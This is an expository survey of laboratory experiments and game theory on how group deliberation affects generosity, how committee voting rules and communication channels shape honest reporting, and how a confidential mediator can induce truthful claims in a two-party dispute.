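### Dividing money with a refugee organisation

Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, let every group talk but varied the decision rule. At a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 216 people each decided how to split 10 points, worth €0.50 apiece, between themselves and a local refugee organisation. They made this choice three times: alone, then as a group of three after an anonymous typed chat of up to 15 minutes, then alone again.

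Some groups used the median rule, under which the middle vote sets the outcome. If the members vote to keep 4, 6 and 10 points, each keeps 6, and the most selfish member gains nothing by voting to keep more. In the other groups, all three members had to agree, or there was no allocation.

Jachimowicz and Puppe called people selfish if they had kept more than six points in the first round, generous if they had kept fewer, and fair if they had kept exactly six. They had planned to draw the line at five but moved it after seeing that the median first choice was six. Some groups were like-minded, with three selfish or three generous members, and the others were mixed. The average number of points kept was as follows:

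| Members | Number of people | Alone, before | Vote in the group | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, in a mixed group | 58 | 8.81 | 6.52 | 8.45 |
| Selfish, in a like-minded group | 48 | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Fair, in a mixed group | 24 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.25 |
| Generous, in a mixed group | 50 | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.26 |
| Generous, in a like-minded group | 36 | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Everyone | 216 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

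Selfish members of mixed groups changed most, giving up 2.3 points on average. Even selfish people who met only others like themselves gave up almost 1.9. Generous members moved the other way, but by much less, so the refugee organisation gained overall.

Chance cannot be the main reason selfish members' second choices were more moderate. When researchers sort people by an extreme first choice, the second is often more moderate just by chance, but the third would then have stayed moderate too. Selfish members' third choices instead went most of the way back to their first.

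The decision rule made little difference. Groups kept an average of 5.3 points when they had to agree and 5.7 under the median rule, and the gap is not significant. Under the median rule, 29 of the 37 groups voted unanimously although they did not have to. The requirement to agree seemed to restrain people further only in like-minded selfish groups, which kept 6.8 points when they had to agree and 7.6 under the median rule. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only eight groups under each rule and the test treats the three members of a group as independent.

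The deliberation was also limited. Conversations lasted about five minutes, and in some groups the first person to speak proposed an uncontroversial split that the others accepted without debate. Because every group could chat, it is unclear whether the moderation came from giving reasons or just from having to agree on a number with two other people.

*Deliberation and Polarization*, the 2026 version of the study, has the same number of participants and the same main results. Selfish members of mixed groups gave up the most, generous members kept slightly more, and both effects disappeared when people decided alone again. The introduction to the 2025 paper mistakenly describes selfish members of mixed groups as withholding even more than before, which contradicts its tables. The 2026 abstract corrects this to match the tables.

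### Talking compared with writing alone

An experimenter can separate the effect of conversation from the effect of deciding jointly by letting people talk and then having each choose separately. The comparison group should think about the question for just as long without talking. Two teams have done this, and both found that conversation made people less selfish.

Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026), in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, put 240 people in Lyon into groups of five and randomly assigned each person a position from rich to poor. Everyone then privately ranked seven ways of dividing money within the group. The most unequal division gave the richest member €26.50 and the poorest €1.50, out of a total of €60. The equal division gave all five members €11, for a smaller total of €55. Under the equal division, the two rich members got less, the two poor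 members got more and the middle member got the same.

In 35 groups, the members then chatted for ten minutes. In 13 others, each member saw how many people in the group had ranked each division first and spent ten minutes writing an essay on the arguments. Everyone then ranked the divisions again. The share who put the most unequal division first fell from 40 percent before the chat to 20 percent after it, while the share who put the equal division first rose from 46 to 65 percent.

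Ferreira and colleagues also scored each full ranking from 0 to 1. The score is in effect the share of all pairs of divisions in which the participant preferred the more equal one. It rose from 0.52 to 0.71 after a chat but only from 0.52 to 0.57 after an essay, and the difference between the two rises is significant (*p* = 0.02). Among the rich members, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.39 after a chat and from 0.08 to 0.12 after an essay.

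In *How to talk about an out-group*, Biermann, Hüning and Mechtenberg (2021) studied generosity towards people who were absent from the conversation, whereas in Lyon the people who stood to gain took part in it. They paired 488 pupils from 13 schools in Berlin and Hamburg and gave each pair €18 to divide between a charity for unaccompanied refugee minors and the pupils' own class funds. About two thirds of the pupils discussed the decision with their partner in a seven-minute anonymous chat, while the rest wrote private notes. Each pupil then voted for an amount, and the computer carried out one of the pair's two votes at random.

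On average, pupils who had chatted voted to give away 71 percent of the money, and pupils who had written notes voted to give away 62 percent. The schools had volunteered for a study on sharing with refugees, so probably few of the pupils were hostile to refugees. Money the pupils kept went to their classmates rather than to themselves, so keeping it was less clearly selfish than in Karlsruhe.

Ferreira and colleagues list an earlier experiment on deliberation and altruism, Sulkin and Simon's *Habermas in the Lab* (2001), among studies in which non-binding talk moved people away from purely self-interested choices.

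### Groups that gave no more, or less

Cason and Mui reported in 1997 that teams were more generous than individuals in a dictator game. But Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found that teams were more selfish when they had the same people decide both alone and in teams, in *Group Polarization in the Team Dictator Game reconsidered* (2009). The most selfish member had the strongest influence on a team's decision. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus cite two later studies, from 2014 and 2016, that found no difference between teams and individuals.

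Doerrenberg and Feldhaus found no difference between how much pairs and individuals took from an association in an experiment with 282 people in Cologne. They set aside €6 per participant for the association, and each participant could take up to €5 of it. Every euro taken cost the association €1.20. Some people decided alone after writing about the decision for five minutes. Others chatted anonymously in pairs for up to five minutes and then privately entered an amount. If the two entries differed, neither the pair nor the association got anything.

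Doerrenberg and Feldhaus tested whether discussion helps only when the cause is good enough to make selfishness embarrassing. They told some participants that the association supported children with cancer and told others only that it was an association. People took considerably less from the children's charity, and this was equally true of pairs and individuals. So a sympathetic recipient cannot by itself explain why groups gave more in Karlsruhe.

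The method of comparison can't explain the opposite results either, because Luhan and colleagues and Jachimowicz and Puppe both compared the decisions people made in groups with those the same people made alone.

The need to agree is a more plausible explanation. In Lyon and in the German schools, nobody had to reach agreement, and talk made people more generous. In Cologne, the partners' decisions had to match. Suppose one partner wants each of them to take €4 and the other wants each to take €1. The generous partner cannot protect the association by holding out, because it then loses everything, whereas it keeps €1.20 of each €6 if she gives in. Her partner also loses money if they fail to agree, so the rule does not determine who will yield, but it does lead generous members, as well as selfish ones, to make concessions.

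On this view, the Cologne and Karlsruhe results are more similar than they appear, and whether a group ends up more generous than its members depends on which side gives up more. Joint decisions in Cologne varied less than individual ones, as expected if both sides compromised. Both sides also compromised in Karlsruhe, but the selfish members gave up more, so the average became more generous.

That may depend on who is in the group. Jachimowicz and Puppe found that selfish members strongly influenced mixed groups with no generous member, but that one generous member was enough to cancel that influence. They also cite Cason and Mui as showing that generous members often dominate mixed groups, the opposite of what Luhan and colleagues observed.

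Visibility may also matter. Ferreira and colleagues describe the choices in Cason and Mui's experiment as publicly known, whereas partners in Cologne were anonymous and entered their amounts in private. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus note that an anonymous chat probably exerts little social control. But the chats in Karlsruhe, Lyon and the schools were anonymous too, so visibility can explain only part of the disagreement between the results. Some of it may also be chance, since an effect as modest as the one in the schools would be easy to miss with the 95 pairs and 92 individuals in Cologne.

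### Persuaded or ashamed

A selfish member who votes for a generous division may have been persuaded by the arguments, or he may still want the money but be ashamed to say so. His behavior during the meeting looks the same either way. A later choice made alone should show which explanation is right, since he would stay generous only if he had been persuaded.

In the Karlsruhe experiment, the choices people made alone before and after the group decision did not differ significantly in any type of group. Jachimowicz and Puppe conclude that members had not been persuaded. This fits their reading of the chats, in which selfish members often proposed keeping less than they had just kept in private, and some concealed what they had done.

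The German pupils also held back negative views in the chats. Biermann and colleagues had two coders mark every message that expressed a view on refugees or on donating. Of these messages, 31 percent were negative in the private notes but only 21 percent in the chats, although the two sets of pupils had started with similar attitudes. Positive views were about as common in both.

But shame did not make pupils more generous from the start, since the first amount suggested in a chat was no higher, on average, than what the note-writers gave (*p* = 0.51). The extra generosity appeared only in the final votes. Biermann and colleagues suggest that because pupils kept their negative views to themselves, each thought the other's attitude was more favourable than it was, and followed it. If so, one pupil's embarrassment helped to persuade the other, and the two explanations can both be true.

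The Lyon experiment allows a finer separation because participants ranked the divisions a third time, after moving to a new group with which they had no contact. Ferreira and colleagues reasoned that persuasion should survive the move, while attachment to the old group should not. They also assumed that people who wrote essays could compare themselves with others but could not be persuaded by them. Writing *chat*₂ for the average score of the chat groups in the second ranking, and so on, they split the total change into three parts:

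attachment to the group = *chat*₂ − *chat*₃

comparison with others = *essay*₂ − *essay*₁

persuasion = *chat*₃ − *essay*₃

| | Total change | Attachment | Comparison | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 0.190 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Rich members | 0.312 | 0.228 | 0.013 | 0.070 |
| Middle members | 0.214 | 0.020 | 0.069 | 0.125 |

About three quarters of the change among rich members disappeared with the old group. Almost all the change among middle members, who had no money at stake, lasted. The estimates for persuasion are imprecise and none is significant alone, but persuasion and comparison are jointly significant in every row. Chats with more arguments for equality or fairness were also followed by larger shifts.

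Simple shame does not fit the rich members' behavior, however, because nobody learned how they had ranked the divisions. They still became more egalitarian while they belonged to the group they had talked to. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to a bond with the group. The rich members could equally have felt an obligation to the people with whom they had just agreed that equality was fair, much as people in other experiments kept promises that nobody could check. Ferreira and colleagues doubt this because promises were rare in the chats, but their design cannot rule it out.

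Generous people can also give way without being persuaded. At the end of the Cologne experiment, participants could donate part of their €4 attendance fee to the same association. Some group members had wanted to take less than their pair did but had gone along with the decision. They tried to make up for it by giving more than twice as much as other group members.

These results suggest that arguments can change the minds of people who lose nothing by agreeing, such as the middle members in Lyon and the Nairobi team members who came to prefer a more profitable task. People with money at stake mostly behave better for as long as they are dealing with the group. To learn how much of this is due to shame, an experimenter would have to vary separately whether members must state their reasons aloud and whether the others will see their choices, which none of these researchers did. A group that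 wants restraint from members with money at stake has good reason to make the binding decision at the meeting rather than rely on them to honor the spirit of the meeting afterward.

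## Getting truthful reports before a committee votes

Members of the Nairobi teams had little reason to lie to one another, since a better task paid everyone more. Members of many committees have more reason to lie. The members of a hiring panel may all want a good appointment but disagree about whether a bad hire is worse than missing a good one. Each also knows something about the candidate that the others cannot check. The member who is keenest to appoint can make an appointment more likely by exaggerating what a referee told him on the phone.

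### When one report decides the outcome

A small example shows why theorists expect honest reporting to fail here. A committee of three must choose red or blue, and each is equally likely to be correct. Each member privately receives a clue that is right 70 percent of the time. The members announce their clues simultaneously and then vote by majority.

All three members want the decision to match the true state, but they weigh the two mistakes differently. Two strict members want red only if they are more than 80 percent sure, because they consider wrongly choosing red four times as bad as wrongly choosing blue. The third member wants red if he is more than 60 percent sure.

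| Red clues among the three | Chance that the state is red | Strict members want | Third member wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | red | red |
| 2 | 70% | blue | red |
| 1 | 30% | blue | blue |
| 0 | 7% | blue | blue |

Suppose everyone reports honestly and believes the others. The strict members hold the majority, so the committee chooses red only after three red reports. The third member's report matters only if the other two clues are both red, so he can assume they are when deciding what to report. If his own clue is blue, there are then two red clues and one blue, and red is 70 percent likely. That is enough for him to want red but not enough for the strict members, so he falsely reports a red clue.

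The strict members can follow the same reasoning and realise that he will report red whatever his clue. They therefore learn nothing from his report and rely on their own two clues. When both are red, they estimate the probability of red at 84 percent and choose it. In about one case in ten, his clue is blue and theirs are both red, so they choose red, although they would have chosen blue if they had known all three clues.

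*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) shows that when members know one another's preferences and could still disagree after sharing all their clues, there is no equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly and then votes for the option that looks best to them.

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) argues that a committee does worse if members declare their leanings first, because members share all their information only when they are uncertain about one another's preferences.

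In the example, uncertainty about the other members' thresholds can discourage lying. Suppose the third member suspects that the other two may share his 60 percent threshold. If they do, the committee chooses red after two red reports, so his report is decisive when the other two clues are split. If his own clue is then blue, only one of the three clues is red and he wants blue, but falsely reporting red would make the committee choose red.

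Suppose a committee member loses 3 from a wrong choice of red and 2 from a wrong choice of blue. If he reports red when his clue is blue, he reduces his average loss by 0.5 if the others are strict and both have red clues. He increases it by 1.5 if the others share his threshold and their clues are split, and a split is twice as likely as two red clues. He should therefore tell the truth unless he thinks the odds that the others are strict are better than six to one.

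But the strict members must also want to be honest. If they think the others are probably lenient, they have a reason to hide red clues. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation*, a 2007 paper on voting with private beliefs and values, states that truthful equilibria exist in its model only if members of every possible preference type are optimistic that most of the group shares their type. This condition is hard to meet in a divided committee. Odora's *Deliberation and Voting* finds that in a sufficiently large electorate with partly conflicting interests, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule.

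Requiring unanimity makes honesty harder still in Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model. Under unanimity, full sharing is possible only if all members know they have identical preferences. Because any member can veto, the decision depends on whoever is hardest to convince, so the others have a reason to overstate their case. These results assume that nobody can prove what their clue was. Later theoretical work found that unanimity can do better than other rules when members can back their reports with verifiable evidence.

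### Straw votes and free conversation

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey ran an early test in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They varied group size (three or six people), the decision rule (majority or unanimity) and whether members took a non-binding straw vote first. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own clue pointed to innocence. Game theory roughly predicts this, because under that rule a juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict, and their votes are evidence of guilt.

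*Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2017) reports on juries whose members all had the same preferences, so they had no obvious reason to lie in the straw vote. About 5 percent of their reports were false anyway, and listeners were somewhat sceptical of what others reported. Evidently, even a committee with shared preferences will get some false reports, whether from confusion or mischief.

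Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, gave members a reason to lie and more freedom to talk. They varied members' preferences from common to conflicting, and had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Some groups voted without talking, while others could exchange free-form messages first. Members knew their own preferences but not each other's.

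Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. Most members made their messages public and truthfully revealed their clues, and the messages predicted the group's choice well. According to Le Quement and Marcin, members usually reported honestly and then voted for whichever colour most members had reported.

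The gap between the rules shrinks because, if members pool their clues and then all vote for the option the clues favour, it doesn't matter whether the rule requires half the votes, two thirds or all of them. Gerardi and Yariv showed in 2007 that free communication makes a wide range of voting rules equivalent in theory, in that the same outcomes are possible under each. In Goeree and Yariv's experiment, groups tended to reach a good outcome. Brandts, Gerhards and Mechtenberg (2021), in *Deliberative structures and their impact on voting under economic conflict*, report that these groups chatted for only 26 seconds on average, although they had no time limit.

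This does not show that people would be equally honest in the committee in the worked example. Uncertainty about the others' preferences weakens the incentive to lie, and free conversation may create goodwill. Le Quement and Marcin therefore removed both the uncertainty and the free conversation.

### Honesty when preferences are known

In Le Quement and Marcin's experiment, 384 students in Bonn made decisions in committees of three for 20 rounds, with new partners drawn from a pool of six each time. The computer picked a red or a blue jar. In half of the sessions, each member privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour 70 percent of the time, and then announced "red" or "blue" to the others. In the other half, all members saw the same three balls, so nobody could lie.

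Each member was known to favour one of two colours. A correct decision for a member's favoured colour earned that member 160 points, a correct decision for the other colour earned 40, and any wrong decision earned 10. A member who simply maximised expected earnings would choose their favoured colour whenever it was at least one-sixth likely to be correct, which in practice meant always, except when all three balls were the other colour. Some committees were united, with all three members favouring the same colour, while others were split two to one.

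In the divided committees, theory predicts that the odd one out will send uninformative messages and the others will ignore him. Neither happened.

| Member's position | False reports when the ball was the disfavoured colour | False reports when the ball was the favoured colour |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a divided committee | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| In the majority of a divided committee | 14.9% | 0.5% |
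| In a united committee | 10.2% | 0.7% |

People lied almost only in the direction that suited them, so most of the lies were not mistakes. But even minority members told the truth almost four times out of five when they had a reason to lie. They lied significantly more than members of united committees, but the difference between them and the majority members of divided committees was only marginally significant. Majority members gave the minority member about as much weight as they gave each other.

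Lying after an unwelcome ball raised a member's earnings by an average of 12 points, from about 47 to 59. Divided committees earned 76 points per member when they had to rely on reports and 80 when everyone saw the balls. Lying and mistrust therefore reduced earnings by about 5 percent, a difference that was only marginally significant.

### Kindness, conscience or a simple rule

Members may have reported honestly because they cared about the whole committee's earnings. In a divided committee, the total is highest when the decision follows the majority of clues, so members who wanted to maximise it would have no reason to lie. Le Quement and Marcin tested this explanation in the sessions where everyone saw all three balls. Members who cared about the total should have voted for their favoured colour less often in divided committees than in united ones, but the committee's composition made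 no difference.

In a later task, participants decided alone and their choices affected nobody else's earnings, so kindness could not explain a choice that lowered their own. Even then, 70 percent followed the majority of the balls, and only 27 percent used the rule that maximised their expected earnings.

Le Quement and Marcin think that most people simply report truthfully and vote with the majority of reports. The few who are more strategic assume that everybody else does this, lie when it helps them and vote for their own interest. Economists call this a level-*k* model, where *k* is the number of steps ahead a player reasons.

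The data fit this division fairly well. About 82 percent of people mostly told the truth but followed their own best voting rule only 24 percent of the time. The other 18 percent lied at least half the time when their ball was the wrong colour, and followed their best voting rule 60 percent of the time. So the same people tended to be strategic in both stages. Le Quement and Marcin call this part of their analysis exploratory because it sorts people by their own behaviour and some categories contain only about a dozen people.

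Another explanation is that people dislike lying, but the Bonn data give this only mixed support. Participants' aversion to lying, measured in a separate test, explained little of their behaviour overall, but among those who lied at least once, it correlated strongly with how often they lied.

Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, designed an experiment in which an honest person could still vote selfishly. In Berlin, 186 people played 50 rounds in committees of three. Each clue about the correct decision was right 60 percent of the time. In one version, every member earned 40 points if the committee decided correctly, plus a 10-point bonus for voting red, whether or not red was right. In the other version, a correct decision paid 35 points and the bonus was 15.

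Members face a free-rider problem. If the clues favour blue, they want the committee to choose blue, but each would rather take the bonus and leave the blue votes to the other two. Some committees decided by majority, while others had three attempts to agree. If they failed, the computer recorded red votes for everyone.

People with a blue clue reported it truthfully between 84 and 87 percent of the time in all four versions, whether or not telling the truth earned more points. Under majority rule with the larger bonus, falsely reporting red earned slightly more than the truth (27.7 versus 26.4 points), and 13 percent did it. With the smaller bonus, falsely reporting red earned less (25.5 versus 27.9), and 16 percent did it.

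Dislike of lying could explain those reports, but not the votes. In a majority committee with the larger bonus, if all three members have truthfully reported blue, blue is 77 percent likely to be right. If a member's vote decides the outcome, voting blue raises his expected earnings from the decision by (0.77 − 0.23) × 35, or about 19 points. But a blue vote always costs him the 15-point bonus, so it pays only if his vote is decisive at least 79 percent of the time. His vote is decisive only when the other two disagree, which happens at most half the time if they vote independently and are equally likely to vote blue.

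An honest but selfish member should therefore always vote red in this version. Yet 68 percent of people who had a blue clue, reported it and saw three blue reports voted blue. Similar votes in other situations helped the committees decide better than models of selfish voters predict. The table shows how often the committees chose the colour that most of their private clues favoured.

| | Majority, bonus 10 | Majority, bonus 15 | Unanimity, bonus 10 | Unanimity, bonus 15 |
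|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for selfish members | 62% | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted for selfish members who never lie | 60% | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted for members who treat their clues as almost certain | 92% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Observed | 68% | 67% | 78% | 73% |

Breitmoser and Valasek favour overreaction as the explanation, meaning that people treat the latest information as more reliable than it is. The observed results fall between those predicted for selfish members who update accurately on their clues and those predicted for members who treat their clues as almost certain, which suggests partial overreaction. A model with accurate updating and random errors accounted for about 40 percent of observed behaviour, and allowing for overreaction raised this to 87 percent. Dislike of lying and limited reasoning had smaller effects.

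In the worked example, members would have no reason to lie if they all overreacted to the clues. Suppose all three treat their 70 percent clues as 90 percent accurate. After two red clues and one blue, they would think red was 90 percent likely, and all three would want red. They would agree after every possible combination of clues, so none could gain from a false report.

Overreaction could also explain why the Bonn participants followed the majority of the balls when deciding alone. Anyone who thought each ball was more than 83 percent accurate would have expected to earn the most by doing so.

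Breitmoser and Valasek also argue against limited reasoning on the grounds that participants correctly anticipated how truthful the others would be. This is evidence against models in which people expect others to act at random. It is weaker evidence against Le Quement and Marcin's version, in which strategic members assume, mostly correctly, that others are honest. Both accounts can be partly true, since most people may overrate their clues while a minority sees the opportunity this creates.

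### Who may speak to whom

Brandts and colleagues studied a sharper conflict, in which only some members had information and telling the truth could cost them money. They put 468 students in Hamburg into groups of six for 20 rounds. Three members of each group were informed and received clues that were 70 percent accurate, while the other three received none. All six then voted on three policies, and the one with the most votes won. The payoffs to each member depended on the state of the economy:

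| Policy | Good state: informed / uninformed | Bad state: informed / uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 20 | 10 / 0 |
| B | 0 / 0 | 20 / 10 |
| C | 0 / 10 | 0 / 20 |

In the good state, everyone wants policy A. In the bad state, B gives the group the most points in total, but selfish uninformed members prefer C. If the informed members admit that the state is bad, they will vote for B and the others for C, and the tie will give each informed member 10 points on average. If they instead convince the others that the state is good, the others will vote for A, and the tie between A and B will give each informed member an average of 15.

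Brandts and colleagues compared silence with three ways of organising a typed chat. In the open version, everybody could write to everybody. In the one-way version, only informed members could write, and all six read the messages. In the closed-door version, informed members conferred privately for a minute, then wrote to the whole group for another minute. In the table, a lie means that at least two informed members reported the good state although most of their clues had indicated the bad one. The last two rows show the increase over silent groups, in percentage points, in how often uninformed members voted for the efficient policy.

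| | Open | One-way | Closed-door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed subgroups that lied about a bad state | 22% | 11% | 35% |
| Gain in efficient votes when clues indicated the good state | +53 | +43 | +35 |
| Gain in efficient votes when clues indicated the bad state | +19 | +11 | +6 |

Brandts and colleagues found that informed members lied significantly less often in the one-way chat, where nobody could answer them, than in either the open or the closed-door chat. The difference between the open and closed-door chats was not significant. The researchers had expected more inclusive discussion to make the informed members more honest.

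Informed members were more honest in the one-way chat than in the open chat, but this did not improve the votes, because uninformed members seemed unaware of the extra honesty and trusted the reports no more. Uninformed members who could speak were also more willing to accept the compromise policy, B, when informed members admitted that the state was bad. The open chat led to efficient votes more often than the one-way chat, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Its lead over the closed-door version was clear. A committee that judged the channels only by the number of lies would therefore pick the one-way chat, and might get worse decisions.

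The results give more reason to prevent private caucuses than to silence part of the group. Brandts and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pronin and Woon (2017) on dividing a budget between the players and a public good. The group provided too little of the public good when some members could exchange private messages before the public discussion.

In all three versions, however, lying rose by about 1.2 percentage points per round, and uninformed members' trust in good news fell by about 2.3 points per round. In the open chat, disrespectful language from informed members and uncooperative talk from uninformed ones made the decline worse. Participants changed partners every round, so they could not build a reputation for honesty. Honesty and trust might decline less in a standing committee, but its members will probably behave worse after many disputes than a single laboratory meeting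 would suggest.

### Members who reason further ahead

Honesty in these experiments depends heavily on most people not looking for the profitable lie. Le Quement and Marcin (2016), in an earlier version of their paper, warn that real committees usually have more than three members, so they are likely to include some strategic ones, whose lies the others will believe. If 18 percent of people are strategic, as in Bonn, a randomly chosen committee of three has a 45 percent chance of including at least one strategic person, and a committee of twelve has a 91 percent chance. Committees of experienced negotiators or lobbyists may have many more strategic members.

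If every member anticipates how the others will report, false reports no longer fool the listeners, but the committee can still choose badly. Suppose that the strict members in the worked example choose red only if they are more than 90 percent sure of it. Three honest red reports would make them 93 percent sure, so they would choose red, which the third member also wants. But once they realise that he reports red whatever his clue, they can never be more than 84 percent sure, so they always choose blue. All three clues are red in about 18 percent of cases, and in those cases the committee chooses blue even though every member would want red if they knew all the clues. The third member would benefit if he could prove that he was telling the truth.

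A committee of such people should therefore ask for documents or data rather than opinions wherever members can supply them. It should also not ask members for their preferences before they report what they know. The second precaution would have prevented few lies among the Bonn students, because few of them exploited what they knew about the others, but strategic members would exploit it more.

The best decision rule depends on why members might mislead each other. If they disagree about how much evidence is enough, Austen-Smith and Feddersen's argument is a reason to avoid unanimity. If they agree on that but each would rather someone else cast the unpopular vote, unanimity can support honest reports because nobody can leave that vote to the others, as Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) show in *The Value of Consensus*. The Berlin committees chose the colour favoured by their clues more often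 under unanimity than under majority rule. If neither evidence nor the decision rule removes the reason to lie, the committee can change who hears the reports, for example by having members report in confidence to a third party.

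## Sending messages through a confidential mediator

A committee member who lies to his colleagues might tell the truth to an outsider who promises not to repeat it. But his information is useful only if the outsider acts on it, and then the others may work out what he said. In 1991 the game theorist Roger Myerson showed how a mediator can get around this problem by controlling how much each party learns about the other, even if she has no money to hand out, no power to enforce a decision and no knowledge of her own about the parties.

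Most experiments on such mediators concern disputes between two parties rather than committee votes. For example, two department heads may claim the same budget and take the matter to the board if they can't settle. Both lose time and goodwill if they argue before the board, and the one with the stronger case wins. Each knows how strong his own case is and gains if the other overestimates it.

### How honesty can pay

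Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, worked out the best rules for a mediator in a dispute of this kind. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, turned their model into a game that people could play.

Two players dispute a prize worth 1. Each is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only his own strength. If they don't agree on how to divide the prize, they fight and it shrinks to 0.7. A strong player who fights a weak one takes the whole 0.7, while two equally matched players get 0.35 each.

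Every fight destroys 0.3, so the players would do better overall by always settling. But they can't just agree to split everything evenly. A strong player who doesn't know his opponent's strength expects fighting to earn him 0.7 half the time and 0.35 the other half, or 0.525 on average, so he turns down 0.5. Talking directly doesn't help, because a weak player who admits his weakness invites a strong opponent to demand 0.7. The weak player therefore has good reason to claim that he is strong, so nobody can believe such claims.

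A mediator can do better by asking each player in private whether he is strong or weak and then recommending a division according to a rule that both players know in advance:

| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 0.5 each |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 0.7 for the strong player and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, or 0.5 each with probability 3/8 |
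| Both strong | Recommends 0.5 each with probability 1/2, or walks away with probability 1/2 |

Either player may reject the recommendation. If one does, or if the mediator walks away, they fight.

The rule blurs what the mediator passes on. A strong player who receives an offer of 0.5 can't tell whether his opponent is strong or weak, so a weak player who confesses his weakness doesn't always pay for it. The rule also commits the mediator to abandon some disputes that she could have settled, which makes false claims of strength risky. If everyone else is honest and accepts the recommendations, a weak player can expect to earn:

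| A weak player reports | Against a weak opponent | Against a strong opponent | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 5/8 × 0.3 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| Strong | 5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.625 | 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.25 | 0.4375 |

A weak player gains nothing by lying. If the mediator instead always recommended an even split when both players claimed to be strong, a lie would earn a weak player 0.5 against a strong opponent and 0.5625 on average. Weak players would then all claim to be strong.

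A strong player must also be willing to accept 0.5. When he receives this offer, either his opponent is also strong and the mediator did not walk away (probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16), or his opponent is weak and the mediator chose the even split (probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16). Given this offer, his opponent is therefore strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. Fighting would earn him 4/7 × 0.35 + 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.5 on average, the same as the offer, so he may as well accept.

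If everyone reports honestly and accepts, fights occur only when the mediator walks away from two strong players. This happens in 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of disputes, so the other 87.5 percent end peacefully.

### What the mediator's power consists of

Without blurring, the mediator could achieve peace in at most 80 percent of cases in this game. A strong player who knew that his opponent was weak would fight rather than accept less than 0.7, so the mediator would have to give him 0.7 every time. Weak players would then be more tempted to claim strength, and she would have to walk away more often to deter them. Players who told each other the truth directly could also do no better than 80 percent, because each would know the other's strength.

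Hörner and colleagues also found that their mediator prevents as many fights as an arbitrator who can impose a division. In this game, an arbitrator would give a strong player 0.625 against a weak one. A mediator can't recommend 0.625, because the strong player would realise that his opponent was weak and fight for 0.7. Instead, the mediator can recommend 0.7 five times out of eight and 0.5 otherwise. The strong player will accept either offer, and he still gets 0.625 on average.

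This result depends on the mediator keeping her promise to walk away. When both players claim to be strong, she would do more good in that dispute by recommending an even split, but if players expect her to do this, weak players have no reason to be honest. Hörner and colleagues say mediation without this commitment may be no better than direct talk. Casella and colleagues think professional mediators can make the commitment because they have long-term reputations to protect. A colleague who mediates once, as a favour, will find it harder to convince people that she would let the talks fail.

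Whether a mediator helps also depends on what kind of information is private. In this game, a player's strength affects what both players earn from a fight. In 2010 Fey and Ramsay analysed a very similar dispute in which each side privately knew only its own cost of fighting, and found that a mediator could not improve on direct communication.

### More honesty but no more peace

Casella and colleagues tested the scheme with 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Players were strong with probability 1/2, as in the example, in half of the sessions and with probability 1/3 in the other half. The lower probability makes lying more tempting, because a weak player who claims to be strong will usually meet another weak player and get the larger share. The best rule is therefore harsher. If one player reports strong and the other weak, the mediator recommends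 a split of 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 3/4 and otherwise walks away. If both report strong, she always walks away. Under this rule, her recommendations don't need to obscure what the players reported, and 78 percent of disputes should end peacefully.

Everyone played the game in three ways, for 20 rounds each, with a new random partner every round:

- *Direct talk:* the players told each other that they were strong or weak, or stayed silent. Then each demanded 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of the prize, or walked out.
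- *Computer mediator:* the players reported privately to a computer that followed the best rule, which the experimenters displayed on a screen throughout.
- *Human mediator:* the players reported privately to another participant, who could recommend any of the same divisions or walk away. Everyone also took a turn as mediator.

Half of the sessions began with direct talk and half with the computer mediator, after some practice rounds without any communication.

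| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports by weak players, strong with probability 1/2 | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Honest reports by weak players, strong with probability 1/3 | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Disputes settled peacefully, strong with probability 1/2 | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Disputes settled peacefully, strong with probability 1/3 | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent. Strong players reported their strength honestly at about the same rate in all three versions. But the computer mediator led to no more peaceful settlements than direct talk, and its settlement rates were more than 30 percentage points below the theoretical maximum.

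Mediation fell short of predictions, whereas direct talk came close to them. When strong players were as common as weak ones, direct talk produced peace in 57 percent of disputes, compared with 59 percent in the equilibria that Casella and colleagues calculated for that version.

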